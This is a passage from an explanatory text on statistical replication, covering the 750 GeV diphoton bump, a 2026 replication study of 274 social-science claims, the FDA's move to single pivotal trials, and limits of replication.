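CMS found a weaker bump at 760 GeV. According to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), its local significance was at most 2.9 standard errors and its global significance was below 1. Adding data from earlier, lower-energy collisions raised these to 3.4 and 1.6. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance of the two experiments above three standard errors and called this "strong evidence for new physics".

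The agreement deserved some weight, since the detectors are separate and two chance bumps would rarely fall at nearly the same mass. But neither team had named 750 GeV before looking at its data, so neither result was a fresh replication of the other. The bumps also differed in width. A bump 45 GeV wide fitted the ATLAS data best, while a much narrower one fitted the CMS data best.

The significance also depended on the model of the background. ATLAS physicists had estimated the number of ordinary photon pairs by fitting a smooth curve across the range of masses. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (2016), Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues tried a more flexible curve, and the local significance fell from 3.9σ to 2σ. They argued that the plentiful data at low masses had almost entirely determined the original curve, and that it fitted poorly around 750 GeV.

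By August 2016, each experiment had collected about four times as much new data as it had originally, at the same energy. If the particle was real and the first ATLAS estimate was right, the new data alone should have shown an excess of about eight standard errors. If the true signal was half that strength, the excess should still have been about four standard errors. Neither experiment found a significant excess near 750 GeV. A result exactly in line with the background would favour the absence of a particle over the half-strength signal by about 2,000 to 1. Chance was probably the main cause of the original bump, because a badly fitting curve would have tended to produce it again.

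The evidence for the Higgs boson had looked much the same at this stage. In December 2011, the largest ATLAS excess, near 126 GeV, was about 3.6 standard errors locally and a little over two globally, and CMS had a weaker excess at almost the same mass. In 2012, both experiments saw the excess again in new data. ATLAS pooled the data from both years to get the 5.9 standard errors it announced.

Physicists had good reason to take the 2011 hint more seriously than the 2015 one. Their standard theory required a Higgs boson and predicted how often it should decay into photons, and earlier experiments had ruled out many of its possible masses. Nothing in the theory required the 750 GeV particle hinted at in 2015. A Bayesian would include this difference in the prior, but the p-values do not reflect it. The new data were strong enough to settle both cases without physicists having to agree on a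 prior.

### A replication of 274 published claims

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, examined the replicability of many claims at once. They randomly sampled 3,900 papers from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics and education. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication. Each eligible paper had to report a positive result, usually one with p < 0.05.

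Which eligible papers were replicated depended on whether a suitable research team was available and could afford the work, so the selection was not random. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims. Independent reviewers checked each team's plan, as did an original author if one was willing, and the team registered the plan before beginning. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate.

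The replication was significant in the same direction as the original finding for 49% of papers, or 55% of claims if each claim counts separately. It was not significant for 40% of papers and significant in the opposite direction for 10%. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria where the data allowed. The table shows some of the results.

| Criterion for success | Share of papers that met it |
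|---|---|
| The pooled data from both studies show an effect | 75% |
| Replication Bayes factor | 50% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | 49% |
| The original estimate lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% |

Pooling gives the highest figure because it includes the original results, all of which were positive. A replication tends to fail the confidence-interval criterion when the original estimate was exaggerated, but it can also fail by finding a larger effect than the original study.

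The effects were much smaller in the replications than in the original studies. Expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that the effect accounts for, which fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which had passed through the significance filter.

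A success rate near 49% could arise because half of the claims were false or because all of them were true but exaggerated. If half were completely false and the other half exactly right, replications with 99.6% power would succeed about 51% of the time. If every claim were true but every original estimate were two and a half times too large, the same replications would have only about 45% power against the true effects, so they would succeed about 45% of the time.

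Similar success rates can also hide real differences. Some teams collected new data, while others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. Their success rates were 48% and 51%, respectively. But the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data and only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. Tyner and colleagues suggest that the replications with existing data may have had less power, which would have lowered their success rate.

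The significant results in the opposite direction are harder to explain. If a true effect is zero, a replication has a 2.5% chance of such a result. Even if every original claim had been false, chance would account for only about a quarter of the 10%. Perhaps some effects reverse in a different population or setting, or some of the statistical models understate the uncertainty in the data.

The 49% success rate is at best a starting point for judging any one original result. It averages over large and small studies, and over results with p-values just under 0.05 and far below it. A reader who knows the original p-value and sample size can estimate the chance of replication more accurately than by using the average. If someone has tried to replicate that result, the new data are much stronger evidence about it than the success rate of 163 other papers.

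### One drug trial or two

Tyner and colleagues replicated claims years after publication, whereas drug regulators have traditionally asked for replication before approving a drug. Under the two-trials rule, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works.

The FDA no longer requires two trials by default. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and since 1997 it has allowed the agency to accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that this would become the normal requirement for new drugs. They said the agency could still ask for a second trial, for instance if a drug's mechanism was vague or the first trial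 measured only a short-term outcome.

The FDA followed this in June with a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which describes two ways to rely on a single trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong outside evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Otherwise the trial itself must be "highly persuasive", in which case early-phase studies may be enough supporting evidence. The guidance is not binding. Public comments closed on 22 September, according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December article in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader.

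Many companies already needed only one trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. The trade publication BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market after a single pivotal trial. Former FDA officials still had concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The European Medicines Agency also accepts single trials but asks for statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", and in September its leaders argued against a rigid one-trial default.

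Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial makes false positives much rarer, but argue that this matters most when companies test substances they have little reason to expect will work. Modern companies, they say, usually know a good deal about how a drug works before the pivotal trial. Their argument is about the base rate, and the table shows how much the base rate matters if each standard trial has 80% power.

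| Requirement | Effective drugs that pass | Mistaken approvals if 10% of drugs work | Mistaken approvals if 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, one-sided p ≤ 0.025 | 80% | 22% | 3% |
| Two trials, each with p ≤ 0.025 | 64% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| One trial twice as large, p ≤ 0.000625 | 77% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The draft guidance also accounts for the base rate, and warns that the usual threshold of 0.025 may be too lenient for a single trial when the drug had a low prior probability of working.

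The last row of the table shows that one trial with the same total number of patients and a stricter threshold protects against chance better than two trials do. It lets through just as few ineffective drugs and more of the effective ones. The better reason for a second trial is that something besides chance may have gone wrong in the first. An exact copy is a poor way to check for this. The FDA notes that two identical trials are open to the same biases, and that two different ones may be more persuasive. A company might test a diabetes drug first in patients who rely on diet and exercise, and then in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

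### When a replication repeats the mistake

Lew writes that fresh data can "always" overcome the conflict between local evidence and global error rates. A replication that removes the conflict can still leave the conclusion wrong, even in a pharmacology laboratory, where experiments are easy to repeat.

The FDA gives an example of a trial with a flaw that replication would not fix. Patients receive either a drug or a placebo without being told which, but the drug has a noticeable effect that reveals who is taking it. The trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, and those who know they are taking the drug may try harder. Suppose the drug group does better by three standard errors, and an identical second trial finds the same. Together the trials are overwhelming evidence that the groups differ. But "the drug helps people walk" and "knowing about the drug makes people try harder"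 can predict exactly the same difference, in which case the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many times the trial is repeated.

In this case, the local evidence and the error rates both support the conclusion that the groups differ. That conclusion is right, but the explanation for the difference is wrong. The investigators have to judge what else could have produced the difference, and then find a design for which the explanations predict different results. They could use an outcome that effort cannot easily change, such as a blood test. Tyner and colleagues also note that, in their own project, an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a cause that nobody took into account.

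### When the replication is a different experiment

A replication can also differ too much from the original study. Pharmacologists work with cell lines, tissue samples and animals, and Lew points out that a result may be correct for one of these but fail in another. Antibodies and other materials can also vary between suppliers and over time. He distinguishes a true result that does not generalise from a false positive, and better statistics could have prevented only the false positive.

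Social scientists have to decide what counts as the same experiment. Tyner and colleagues ask how someone should now repeat a 2009 American study that showed participants President Obama. A new team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, presidents, or leaders in general.

Suppose the original study gave z = 4 and a replication of the same size gives z = 0. The two estimates differ by 4/√2, or about 2.8, standard errors of the difference, which is more than chance would usually produce. Either the studies measured different effects, or selection exaggerated the original estimate. The two z-scores are consistent with both explanations. A defender of the original claim can nearly always find some difference between the studies to blame, so that explanation should count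 for little until someone tests it. If she blames a new batch of antibody, researchers can randomly assign samples to the old and new batches in a single experiment, which tests her explanation on new data as a hypothesis fixed in advance.

### Too little power or too much freedom

A failed replication with low power is weak evidence against an effect, and several such failures add up slowly. If each replication has 25% power, a reader who knows only whether each one succeeded would need eight failures in a row to reach Royall's benchmark likelihood ratio of 8.

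For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients in the world to follow the usual advice to recruit more people. The FDA therefore says in draft guidance that it may accept a threshold above 0.025 in some trials, depending on the consequences of each kind of error and on how large a trial is feasible. Neyman and Pearson recommended much the same in 1933. The regulator still has to judge how much risk of approving a useless drug is worth taking for patients who have no other treatment.

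Replicators also make choices in design and analysis, and in 2019 the psychologist Christopher Bryan and two colleagues argued that this flexibility makes it easy to publish a false failure to replicate. Their example was a dispute over whether talking to people about being "a voter", instead of about voting, raises turnout. This is the reverse of the garden of forking paths, in which flexibility produces false positives. Suppose an effect is real, and a replicator has three reasonable ways to measure the outcome, each with 80% power. If she will announce a failure when any of the three results is not significant, and the results are independent, she has a 49% chance of announcing one. In practice the results would usually be correlated, and the chance would be lower.

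A registered plan stops a researcher from choosing the measure after seeing the results, but it does not make the study a fair test. She could register a measure that is too crude to detect the effect, or run the study when nobody would expect the effect to appear. Bryan and his colleagues warned that registration alone does not solve this problem. Review by the original authors helps, as in the *Nature* project, but they have an interest in the result. Readers still have to judge whether the replication would probably have succeeded if the claim were true, which is close to what Mayo means by a severe test.

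### When nobody can repeat the study

Lew's "always" is too strong for events that happen only once. An economist who thinks a government's policy shortened a recession cannot run the recession again without the policy. If she tried many analyses before finding one that supported her view, she can never collect new data of the same kind to check whether chance misled her. She can still report every analysis she tried, and readers can judge how plausible her explanation was before she began.

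Some replications are possible but unethical. If a well-run trial shows that a drug greatly reduces deaths, doctors could hardly give half of the next group of patients a placebo. The FDA would then look for other support, such as whether the benefit appears across different groups of patients. It might also compare the placebo group with records of untreated patients from outside the trial, to see whether the placebo group did unusually badly. These checks are useful, but the FDA must judge how independent each one is of the original trial, because a subgroup of the original patients shares most of the trial's flaws, while an outside registry shares fewer.

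People can sometimes get fresh evidence about an event they cannot repeat, such as a crime. In the earlier DNA example, the police searched 100,000 profiles and found one match, which gave a probability of about 53% that the man was the source. Suppose his phone records place him near the scene that night, and that this is 20 times as probable if he left the DNA as if he did not. If the records are independent of the DNA evidence, the probability rises to about 96%. The police had already named him before they looked at the records, so the database search gives no reason to discount the phone evidence.
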